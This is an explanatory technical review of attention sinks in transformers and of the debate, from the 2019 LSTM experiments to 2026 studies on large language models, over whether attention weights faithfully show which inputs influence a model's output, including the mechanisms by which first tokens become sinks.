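# Attention Sinks and Whether Attention Weights Show Which Inputs Influence a Transformer's Output

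## What are attention weights, attention sinks and delimiters, and what counts as influence?

An attention sink is a token that receives far more attention in a transformer than its meaning would explain. Transformers are the neural networks behind most current language models, and attention is the operation they use to move information between parts of a text. The usual sinks are the first token and, to a lesser degree, separators such as periods and newlines. MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, written by the researcher who coined the term, dates the discovery to the summer of 2023. Others had already noticed that BERT, an earlier language model, put a surprising amount of attention on periods and separators.

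Sinks are a problem for anyone who reads attention as an explanation. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, suggested as a side benefit that attention might make models easier to interpret. Heavy attention to a word would then be a sign that the model used it. But heavy attention to a period could mean that the period matters, that the sentence it ends matters, or that neither does.

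### From tokens to attention weights

A language model splits text into tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Take this short text as an example:

> The key is in the drawer. Tom opened the drawer.

Many models also put a beginning-of-sequence token in front of the text. The model turns every token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at a given position after a given layer is that position's representation. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel, and a feed-forward network, which treats each position separately. Only the heads move information between positions. The original transformer used stacks of six layers with eight heads per attention module. The newer DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen-14B has 48 layers with 40 heads each, or 1,920 heads.

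Each head multiplies the representation at every position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. To find how much position $i$ attends to position $j$, the head takes the dot product of the query at $i$ and the key at $j$ and divides it by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the key vector. A softmax then turns these scores into positive shares that sum to 1:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{n \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_n/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

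Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $o_i$ is the head's output, a weighted sum of value vectors. The value $v_j$ appears only in the second formula, so the weight determines what fraction of a value vector the head passes on, but not the vector's length or direction. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, write a whole layer's output in the same form, as one sum over all heads and positions, after each head's output matrix maps its values into a common space.

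Suppose the model has read as far as "Tom opened the" and must predict the next word. One head at that last "the" might have these weights (the numbers are invented):

| start token | The | key | is | in | the | drawer | . | Tom | opened | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The sums above stop at $i$ because of the causal mask. A model that generates text from left to right must not use later tokens, so Vaswani and colleagues set the scores of later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes those positions' weights zero. Every position can therefore attend to the first token, but the period after "drawer" is the earliest position that can attend to the whole first sentence.

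The model adds the heads' output to the representation at that position, and the next layer computes its queries, keys and values from the result. After one layer, the vector at the period may already contain information about "key" and "drawer". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in one layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination and raises the score of "Prize". So an attention weight in layer 20 applies to the vector at a position, and the word at that position may account for only a small part of that vector. A low weight on "drawer" also doesn't prove that the model didn't use the word, since information about it may arrive through the vector at the period.

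Some newer models change the formula. OpenAI's GPT-OSS adds a learned term to the denominator of the softmax, so its weights over real tokens sum to less than 1 (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026, *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*). Qwen3-Next keeps the softmax but multiplies each head's output by a factor between 0 and 1.

### Delimiters, sinks and pooling

A delimiter is a token that marks a boundary, such as a period, a comma, a newline, or the [SEP] token that separates passages in BERT. Delimiters are defined by their role in the text and sinks by the attention they receive, so a token can be both. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) examined ten vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In most of them, the main text sink was the first token or one close to it. In InternVL3-8B, it was a newline in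 the system prompt, which received 62% of the attention from the user's question.

A first-token sink is a sink at the first position. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025), which covers 11 model families, uses the term "secondary sinks" for a class of sinks that arise mainly in middle layers, draw less attention and last for a varying number of layers.

Researchers disagree on whether a sink must, by definition, contribute little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that receives high attention but contributes little information. Its numerical criterion is that the total attention a token receives from all positions exceeds $\tau$ times the average total. Since the weights from each position sum to 1, that average is 1 and the threshold is $\tau$. The survey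 gives 1,000 as an example, a total that no token can exceed in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) uses a neutral definition, in which a position is an $\epsilon$-sink for a set of queries if each query gives it a weight of at least $1-\epsilon$, whatever the reason. The neutral definition is safer for periods, because whether a heavily attended period is uninformative is disputed.

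A period means little by itself, but its representation may also contain information from several earlier tokens, such as the rest of its sentence. Gathering information into the representation at one position in this way is called pooling. If the period after "drawer" has pooled its sentence, its vector encodes something like "key, in drawer", and later positions can get this information by attending to a single token.

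### Influence and how to measure it

Influence is how much the model's output changes when an experimenter changes an input or an internal representation. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, take removal as the test: a passage influenced a generated text if deleting the passage would substantially affect the generation. They measure the drop in log-probability,

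$$\log p(Y \mid X) - \log p(Y \mid X \text{ without } s),$$

where $X$ is the input, $s$ the passage and $Y$ the generated text. If the model gives "drawer" a probability of 0.60 after "Tom opened the", and only 0.05 without the first sentence, the drop is $\ln(0.60/0.05)$, or about 2.5. Other researchers compare all the next-token probabilities at once with the KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they separate.

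An attribution is a set of scores that estimate how much each input influenced the output, and its faithfulness is how well those scores agree with measured influence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues test this by removing many random subsets of the input and checking whether the summed scores of what remains correctly rank the resulting probabilities. Cunningham and Muça Cirone use two tests: deleting the highest-scoring tokens should change the output a lot (comprehensiveness), and deleting the lowest-scoring ones should change it little (sufficiency). Neither approach measures whether a passage supports the answer, since a document may contain excellent evidence for a statement that the model would have produced anyway.

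Four interventions are common, and they hold different things fixed.

| Intervention | Applied to the example | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Removing text | Delete the first sentence and run the model on the rest | The words of the second sentence |
| Masking attention | Keep both sentences, but block all attention from the second to the first | All the words |
| Patching a representation | Run the model on "The key is in the basket.", save the vector at the period, and insert it at the same period in the original run | All the words, and every representation that does not depend on the patched one |
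| Resampling a sentence | Have the model write another first sentence and continue from there | Only the text before that sentence |

Patching is the most selective of these methods. Swapping "drawer" for "basket" changes one fact and leaves the grammar and topic as they were, whereas overwriting the vector with zeros destroys everything in it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that putting an altered vector into an intact run tests whether the original was necessary, while putting the intact vector into an altered run tests whether it was sufficient. Both tests can mislead when the model has another way to produce the same effect. Some heads take over when another fails, and in one case they cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

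Resampling suits text that the model wrote itself. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (*Thought Anchors*, 2025) apply it to reasoning traces, the text a reasoning model writes before its final answer. For a given sentence, they generate 100 continuations that keep it and 100 that start just before it, so that the model writes a replacement. They discard the continuations whose replacement means nearly the same as the original, then compare the distributions of final answers in the two sets.

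Resampling measures a total effect. The distinction between total and direct effects comes from causal mediation analysis, which *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) brought to language models. In the paper's example, a drug for a disease causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug's total effect includes the effect of the aspirin. Its direct effect is its effect when aspirin use is held fixed, and its indirect effect is the effect of the change in aspirin use alone.

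Vig and colleagues then gave GPT-2 the prompt "The nurse said that". GPT-2 assigned "he" 0.14 times the probability of "she". When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1, a total effect of 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To measure the direct effect, they made the same swap but held a chosen neuron or head at its original value. To measure the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" and set only that neuron or head to the value it would have had with "man".

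In a reasoning trace, a sentence can affect the answer indirectly by changing the sentences that follow it. A new third sentence may lead to a different tenth sentence, which changes the answer. Resampling includes these indirect effects. Bogdan and colleagues try to isolate the direct effect by masking attention to a sentence while keeping the later text fixed. This effect is direct only with respect to the written text. If no later token can attend to the third sentence, the internal representations of the tenth sentence change even though its words do not, and the answer may depend on those representations. The method also assumes that blocking attention does not push the model into a state so unlike normal operation that its output is uninformative.

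### Carrying content or absorbing attention

That assumption is weakest at sinks, because a position can matter either by carrying content from the input or by receiving attention that a head doesn't need to place on content. Softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head always has to attend to something. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that on one task, where the model must act only when a trigger appears, any single-layer softmax model with vanishing error puts nearly all its attention on a fixed sink at non-trigger positions.

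A model can fail when it loses such a place. MIT HAN Lab describes models that dropped the oldest tokens from memory to save space and began to produce nonsense as soon as the first few were gone. Permanently keeping the first four tokens was enough to keep the models stable over more than 4 million tokens. By the removal test, those tokens had a very large influence, yet they were often just a start marker or a word like "the".

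The arithmetic of the softmax shows how this can happen. When the sink's value vector is close to zero, Fu and colleagues show, the head's output is approximately

$$o_i \approx (1-\alpha_{i,\text{sink}}) \sum_{j \ne \text{sink}} \tilde\alpha_{ij}\, v_j,$$

where $\tilde\alpha_{ij}$ are the other weights, rescaled to sum to 1. The sink works as a volume control. In the example it holds 0.70, so the rest of the text comes through at 0.30 of full strength. Mask the start token and every other weight grows by a factor of 1/0.30, or 3.3. The output may change a great deal although the start token carried nothing. Masking the period does the same on a smaller scale, by a factor of 1/0.85, or about 1.18, on top of removing whatever the period held. For a related reason Cunningham and Muça Cirone leave sinks out of their main removal tests: deleting them does damage that has little to do with meaning.

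Fesser and colleagues separate the two roles in vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, by intervening on the value and the attention in turn. At some sinks, setting the value vector to zero hardly changed the final representations of the patches, while removing the attention to the sink changed them much more. This indicates that those sinks absorb attention. At others, zeroing the value was itself disruptive, so the sink was adding something. That contribution was largely the same for every image, because replacing the value with the same sink's value from a different image did much less damage than inserting an ordinary value. A substantial value vector therefore doesn't prove that a sink carries content from the input. Proving that requires showing that the output changes when the vector is replaced with one from another input.

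Attribution depends on which of these roles a token plays. The period's weight of 0.15 in the example should be credited to "key" and "drawer" if the period has pooled its sentence, but to no word if it absorbs spare attention. Zhang and colleagues found both situations in vision-language models. In four models, a few image tokens took 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the size of the attention output. Editing the keys so that these tokens no longer drew heavy attention moved accuracy by at most three points, but it changed the attention map substantially. In InternVL3.5-8B, the most-attended image token lay on the object in question in 0% of images before the edit and 72% after. In Gemma-4, however, the image sinks in layers with a limited attention window carried values of ordinary size and dominated the output, so a rule that discards every sink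 would be wrong there, even though it would be right for the other four models.

Scoring a whole sentence requires combining its tokens' attention weights into one number. In the example, the seven tokens of "The key is in the drawer." receive a total of 0.28. Cohen-Wang and colleagues would start from that sum, within each head. Bogdan and colleagues average over tokens, which gives 0.04. Taking only the closing period gives 0.15, and averaging the two most attended tokens gives 0.125. Adding ten tokens that receive no attention would lower the mean over all tokens to about 0.016 but leave the other three scores unchanged. Which of these scores, if any, measures how much the sentence mattered?

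## Do attention weights predict which inputs change the output?

A sentence score built from attention weights is useful only if the weights are related to influence, and researchers have argued since 2019 about whether they are. They disagree partly because "attention explains the output" can mean three things: that people find the highlighted words a convincing reason for the output (plausibility), that tokens with higher weights tend to have more influence (correlation), or that the model gave this output because it weighted the tokens this way (causation). Plausibility reveals the least about the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that an explanation can be fluent and persuasive and still miss the computations that influenced the output.

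### The experiments of 2019

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested correlation and causation. Their main model was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector, the hidden state, for each word. A single attention layer gives each hidden state $h_t$ a weight $\alpha_t$, and a final layer with learned parameters $\theta$ turns the weighted sum into a prediction:

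$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

They trained such models to judge the sentiment of film reviews, sort news articles, detect diagnoses in hospital discharge summaries, answer questions about a passage, and decide whether one sentence follows from another.

To test for correlation, the paper compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. Leave-one-out is the change in the output when the word is deleted. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes with the word's input, here with the attention weights held fixed. Agreement was measured with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on about 70% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The mean τ between attention and gradients was about 0.4 for sentiment,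 0.20 for questions about CNN articles, and 0.08 and 0.13 for the two classes in a task that separated hockey posts from baseball posts. The mean τ between attention and leave-one-out ranged from 0.05 to 0.44.

On almost every task, gradients and leave-one-out agreed better with each other than with attention. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that most words in a text are irrelevant and that ranking them arbitrarily could lower τ, but this noise should lower τ equally for every comparison. When they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the τ between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. They suspected that the recurrent network caused the low agreement, since the hidden state at one word can contain information from all the others.

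Disagreement between attention weights and gradients also doesn't reveal which is wrong, because many attribution methods correlate little with each other, according to later work cited by Chaszczewicz (2023) in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*. This objection applies less to comparisons with leave-one-out, which measures influence directly.

Jain and Wallace tested causation by changing the attention weights while keeping the hidden states fixed. In the permutation test, they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and took the median change in the output. For one negative film review, in which the word "waste" had received heavy attention, the median change was 0.006. In the adversarial test, they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the output within 0.01 of its original value, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference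 between the weights by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 to about 0.69, and often found divergences close to the maximum. For the same review, the search moved the attention from "waste" to "was" and the prediction stayed at 0.01. The clearest exception was patients whom the model classified as diabetic. A few words strongly indicated the diagnosis, and moving attention off them changed the prediction a lot.

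Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set chosen attention weights to zero instead of rearranging them, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the classifier changed its decision. Their models sorted Yahoo questions into ten topics and predicted the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Some of these models attended first to the words within each sentence and then to the sentences. Serrano and Smith intervened only on the last attention layer, so in those models they removed the weights on whole sentences.

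Removing the most attended sentence changed the decision in only about 9% to 14% of documents. In 84% to 90%, the decision stayed the same whether that sentence or a randomly chosen one was removed. When the two sentences' effects differed, the most attended sentence nearly always had the larger effect, which is some support for a correlation between attention and influence. But even when their weights differed by 0.4, their effects were often almost equal. Redundancy probably explains some of the small effects. If several sentences in a question are about sport, the classifier can lose any one of them and still choose "Sports", so a small effect doesn't prove that the model ignored the sentence.

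Serrano and Smith therefore also removed items one after another, from the highest weight down, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Attention needed fewer than a random order, but often more than a ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. They trained 16 models whose encoders mix information between words. In ten of them, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention for more than half of the test documents. In all 16, the documents on which the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those on which attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. In models with no such encoder, the decision changed after far fewer removals, and attention did about as well as gradients or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's suspicion that the weight on a position is a poor guide to the word there once an encoder has spread the evidence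 over many positions.

### The reply, and the case for saliency methods

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but rejected the conclusions Jain and Wallace drew from the permuted and adversarial weights. They argued that a trained component computes the weights, and that Jain and Wallace had replaced them separately for each text without showing that any single model would produce all the replacements.

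They also held that "existence does not entail exclusivity". Suppose that three words would contribute 4, 2 and 0 to a classifier's score if each received all the attention. The weights (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) both give a score of 2, although they fall on different words. If the model used the first set of weights, its whole score came through the hidden state of the middle word. That remains true even though the model could have reached the same score by attending to the other two words. An average IMDb review in these experiments had 179 weights feeding a single output number, so such alternatives are easy to find.

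Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran their own tests on the classification tasks, first retraining the models with equal attention weights on all words. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy that combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on the AG News articles and from 0.942 to 0.934 on hockey versus baseball. They dropped both tasks because a model that doesn't need attention is unsuitable for testing whether attention explains its output. On diabetes the score fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706. They also retrained the original model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies by chance. For patients without diabetes, it varied so much that Jain and Wallace's very different adversarial weights looked less unusual.

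Next they took the weights from a trained LSTM, froze them, and used them in a simpler model that processes each word in isolation. Arbitrary weights should be no help to such a model. The F1 scores were:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST (film sentences) | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
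| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model did better with the original LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights contain information about which words matter for the task. This is a weaker result than a correlation between weights and influence, because it doesn't show that the LSTM itself relied on those words in proportion to their weights.

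The adversarial LSTM in the last row answers the complaint about overwriting weights text by text. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a single model to imitate the original's predictions while attending differently, by minimizing

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b),$$

where $a$ is the adversary, $b$ the original model, TVD the distance between their predictions, KL the divergence between their weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the training rewards different attention. They found such adversaries for all four tasks. With average Jensen-Shannon divergences of 0.41 to 0.51, the F1 scores matched the original's and the predictions moved by only 0.014 to 0.036. So a model really can learn to give nearly the same answers with quite different attention, though Jain and Wallace's method had exaggerated how easily. On three of the four tasks the adversary's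 weights were poor guides for the simple model. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the weights carry real information, but that nobody should read them as the one faithful account of a prediction.

None of these experiments tested plausibility, which requires people to judge the highlighted words. Wiegreffe and Pinter noted that if an explanation only has to be plausible, finding a second one doesn't count against the first.

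Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, thought that the dispute had overlooked a simpler option. If a developer wants to know which input words mattered most for a prediction, saliency methods exist for exactly that purpose. One of them, gradient×input, scores word $i$ as

$$\nabla_{x_i} f \cdot x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the word's input vector and $f$ the output. The gradient alone measures sensitivity, meaning how much the output would change if the vector changed. Multiplying by the vector estimates how much the word, as it stands, contributed. Other methods average gradients along a path from a blank input, pass relevance backwards layer by layer, or simply erase the word. All of them follow the computation from the input words to the output, while attention weights describe one point along the way, where the vectors may already have mixed. Attention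 isn't much cheaper either, since a gradient needs only one additional backward pass.

They found it ironic that researchers judged attention by its agreement with gradients when those researchers could have used the gradients themselves. Still, they didn't recommend a particular method. Erasing a word can produce text unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the input is strange rather than because the missing word was important. Giving each word a single score also can't describe how words act in combination.

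### Why the results do not transfer directly to transformers

In the recurrent classifiers of 2019, the last attention layer gave each item a single weight, and the weighted sum went more or less straight to the output. A transformer has hundreds or thousands of heads. Anyone who wants one number per token must choose a head or a layer, or average over them, and a poor result may reflect that choice. (Cohen-Wang and colleagues avoid the choice by learning how much each head should count.)

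Jain and Wallace could shuffle the attention weights without changing any hidden state. In a transformer, however, changing the weights in one layer also changes the weights in later layers, so an experimenter has to decide whether to allow this or hold the later weights at their original values. Bastings and Filippova report a philosophical version of this problem, in which attention can't be an explanation on a strict causal definition because nobody can intervene on it while keeping everything else constant.

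Other differences give attention a larger role in transformers. An LSTM already moves information between words before its attention layer, which helps explain why equal weights hurt performance so little on some tasks. A transformer moves information between words only through attention. Bastings and Filippova cite a similar contrast among the older models, in which uniform weights badly damaged machine translation while random weights hardly affected text classification. The type of attention may matter too. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) used Jain and Wallace's tasks to estimate how much information each hidden state held about the output. In LSTMs with additive attention, an older formula, states that received more attention consistently tended to be more informative. This relationship was weaker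 with the scaled dot-product formula that transformers use, although Jain and Wallace had found little difference between the two formulas.

Mixing information between words before the attention layer weakened the link between attention weights and individual words. This finding probably does apply to transformers, because they mix that information again in every layer.

### Tests on large language models

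*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts how doubts about attention weights led researchers after 2019 to intervene on heads directly. Several studies from 2026 returned to the question of whether attention weights predict which inputs change the output, using current models. Their answers depend heavily on how they removed tokens and which attention weights they used.

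Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, averaged attention over all layers and heads in seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, removed the rest, and checked how often this preserved the model's prediction better than keeping a random set of the same size. Attention beat the random sets more than half the time in 24 of 28 combinations of model and task. Gradients did so in only 14, often because they gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence. This is some evidence against the advice to prefer saliency methods, at least in their simplest form.

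However, the result sometimes reversed when Basu and Chakraborty replaced the unwanted tokens with tokens from other texts instead of deleting them. For Llama 3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, attention's win rate fell from 86.4% to 42.6%, which is worse than random. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, it stayed at about 77%. Only Qwen's result is good evidence of faithfulness, since Llama's depends on the method of removal. Basu and Chakraborty also tested plausibility by comparing the selected tokens with those human annotators had marked as reasons. In the three models they checked, the overlap had no detectable correlation with the win rate.

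Attention from the last layer alone performed worse. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, tested it on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They blanked out input vectors at random, with probabilities based on each method's scores, and adjusted the scores so that every method kept the same expected number of tokens. Without that adjustment, random scores had kept 80 tokens on average and attention only 17, which made the comparison meaningless. When they favored keeping high-scoring tokens, attention averaged 0.49 on one model and 0.46 on the other, against 0.43 and 0.37 for random scores. No method was clearly best. When they favored removing high-scoring tokens, attention did about the same as random scores, with 0.77 against 0.78 on one model and 0.51 against 0.50 on the other. Last-layer attention could therefore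 help find tokens that are sufficient for a prediction, but not the tokens whose removal harms it most.

Nearly equal attention can also accompany opposite behavior. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines prompts that forbid a model to use a particular word. Among the prompts where the model had the strongest tendency to use the word, attention to its mention in the instruction, averaged over heads, was 0.011 when the model used the word and 0.012 when it didn't. This average was useless for predicting the outcome, though it could hide differences in a few heads. The same problem occurs with softmax weights that apply to something other than tokens. In the models studied in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026), each layer assigns weights to the outputs of earlier parts of the network. In the feed-forward layers, the original word embeddings had less than half the weight of the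 most heavily weighted source, but removing them did about five times as much damage as removing that source.

The most favorable results for attention come from Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*. They gave four Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models 576 prompts with single-token answers. For example, a prompt could contain several records, including "river: M", followed by a question about "river". In each prompt, they replaced 12 chosen tokens one at a time and measured the change in the model's preference for its answer. They then compared the sizes of these changes with attention-based scores using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

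| Score for a token | Correlation with the measured effect |
|---|---|
| Strongest weight from the answer position, over all layers | about 0.38 to 0.60 |
| Best single route through the layers (RIFT) | 0.52 to 0.68 |
| All routes added together (attention rollout) | about 0.03 to 0.37 |
| Gradient×input (on the artificial prompts only) | 0.18 to 0.33 |

For comparison, two random replacements of the same token agreed with each other at only 0.59 to 0.71, so even the strongest single weight, averaged over the heads in its layer, was a fair predictor. RIFT improves on it by following a token's information through the whole network. It treats each step from one layer to the next as a wire whose resistance is high where attention is low, and finds the route to the answer with the least total resistance.

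Attention rollout, a standard older method, does badly because of a counting problem. It multiplies the weights along every possible route from a token to the answer and adds up the products. In a model with $L$ layers, a token $d$ positions before the answer has

$$\binom{d+L-1}{L-1}$$

routes. With 28 layers that is 28 routes for the token just before the answer and about $3 \times 10^{27}$ for a token 100 positions back. Early tokens therefore score highly whatever they contain. Attention flow, a related method, ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 Qwen3 prompts.

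Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about periods and sentences. First, much of the correlation comes from distinguishing the relevant record from everything else. On the artificial prompts, simply marking the relevant words would have given a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70, and among the remaining words RIFT's correlation with the measured effects was only 0.19 to 0.33. Second, the 12 tokens that Jin and colleagues chose in advance were all words and answer letters. The correlations therefore exclude the start token and punctuation, where sinks usually form.

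## Why do some tokens attract attention whatever their content?

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) recorded the attention weights of all 144 heads in BERT on 1,000 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. BERT reads text in both directions, and its input has a special token, [CLS], at the start and another, [SEP], after each passage. Heads in early layers often attended to [CLS], heads in middle layers to [SEP], and heads in deep layers to periods and commas. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to [SEP], although its two occurrences made up about 1/64 of the tokens.

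Clark and colleagues found evidence against the idea that [SEP] pools information from its passage for other heads to use. If it did, the heads at [SEP] should attend broadly over the passage, but they gave more than 90% of their attention to [SEP] tokens. By contrast, BERT's training requires the final vector at [CLS] to represent the whole input, and in the last layer, attention from [CLS] was about as spread out as if it were divided evenly over 49 tokens.

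Their alternative was that attending to [SEP] is a "no-op", an operation that does nothing. One head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs, and most words that aren't nouns attend to [SEP] in that head. The gradients pointed the same way. For a loss $\mathcal{L}$, the gradient with respect to one attention weight is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial o_i} \cdot v_j,$$

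so it is small when the value vector $v_j$ is short or points in a direction that doesn't affect the prediction. From layer 5 onward, the gradients for [SEP] were very small. This is good evidence that [SEP] itself added little. It doesn't show that attention to [SEP] has no effect, since the gradient holds the other weights fixed, while in the softmax any weight that [SEP] gains comes from other tokens. The argument also concerns [SEP] only. About periods and commas, Clark and colleagues noted that they are the most common tokens after "the", which might be why BERT treats them differently.

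### Removing the first tokens

In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2024) tested how much worse models predict text when their first tokens are dropped from memory. They ran Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens and measured perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the actual next tokens higher probability. Perplexity was 5,158 when they kept the keys and values of only the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when they kept those of the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Replacing the first four tokens with newlines gave 5.60, so the original words hardly mattered.

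The damage varied between models. Removing the first tokens raised Falcon-7B's perplexity only from 12.12 to 17.90, but raised Llama-2-7B's to 3,360. Keeping one first token brought Llama-2-7B's perplexity down to 11.88, two to 10.51, four to 9.59 and eight to 9.54, so it needed four for a nearly full recovery. Xiao and colleagues suspected that Llama-2 relied on several tokens because its training texts rarely began with the same one. They trained a small model with a special learned token at the start of every text. This model needed only that token, and its perplexity was 18.01 whether they kept one first token or two.

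They argued that sinks form because surplus attention has to go somewhere and the first tokens are visible to all later ones. This explains why the first position is convenient, but not how a token without relevant content gets a high score from almost every query.

### How a token becomes a sink

Work from 2026 has traced most of that mechanism. It begins with the causal mask. The first position can attend only to itself, so each head's output there is simply the token's own value vector, whereas later positions average several value vectors. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, model the consequence with value vectors of length 1 that all have cosine similarity $c$ with a common direction. The expected squared length of a head's output is then

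$$\mathbb{E}\,\|o_i\|^2 = c^2 + (1-c^2)\sum_j \alpha_{ij}^2.$$

The sum is 1 at the first position. It is 0.1 at a position that attends equally to ten tokens, because the parts of the vectors that point in different directions partly cancel. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the length of the attention output falls from 0.87 at the first position to 0.59 at position 64.

A feed-forward network then amplifies this difference. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that in certain early layers a few coordinates of the network's output grow approximately as

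$$\lambda\,(s \cdot \tilde h)^2,$$

where $\tilde h$ is the normalized vector at a position, $s$ a fixed trigger direction and $\lambda$ a very large number. The first token's vector lines up with $s$ and most others don't. The resulting values are called massive activations, and they can exceed ordinary ones by several orders of magnitude. In Qwen3 8B, the seventh of 36 layers adds them and the last two cancel them. Sun and colleagues also put every item of the vocabulary in first position in seven models. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of items developed massive activations there, but they rarely did at later positions. The newlines in Xiao and colleagues' test were therefore nothing special.

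Before each attention layer, the model rescales every vector to a standard length. If a few coordinates are enormous, this step shrinks the others to nearly zero. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, measured the first token's vector in Llama-2-7B after rescaling and found that the largest coordinate was 263 times the average. After rescaling, tokens with massive activations therefore have almost the same vector, whatever word they stand for, so their keys are almost the same too.

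Because a sink's key is nearly constant, training can easily align queries with it. In some heads, ordinary queries lie closer to that key than to the keys of ordinary tokens, so the sink gets a high score from nearly all of them. This requires keys with enough dimensions to keep the sink's key separate from the others. When Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with 8 dimensions per key instead of 128, the sink ratio, a measure of how many heads have a sink, was 4.1% instead of 46.0%.

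Finally, the sink's value vector is usually short. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* reports this for Llama-2-7B-Chat, where the sinks' representations were much longer than those of ordinary tokens but their keys and values were much shorter. Attention to a sink can therefore shrink a head's output, though how much depends on the model and the head.

Li and colleagues tested the start of this chain directly. When they blocked the token at position 10 in Llama-2-7B from attending to anything before it, it became a new sink. They could also create a sink by enlarging the difference between a token's attention output and the average output, but not by multiplying the whole output by the same factor. A sink therefore forms because the token's attention output hasn't been averaged, and a long output vector alone isn't enough to create one.

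### The circuits differ between models

Peng and colleagues removed the start token from several models and counted the heads that gave the first position more than 0.3 of their attention. In Llama-3.1-8B the share of such heads fell only from 94% to 89%, and it didn't change from the third layer on, because the first two layers had rebuilt the sink from position alone. In Mistral-7B the share fell from 87% to 2%. Mistral was trained with a sliding attention window that soon excludes the first token, so they infer that its sink depends on the start token's embedding. Without the start token, Mistral's loss on these short texts fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39, while Llama's rose from 2.66 to 2.79.

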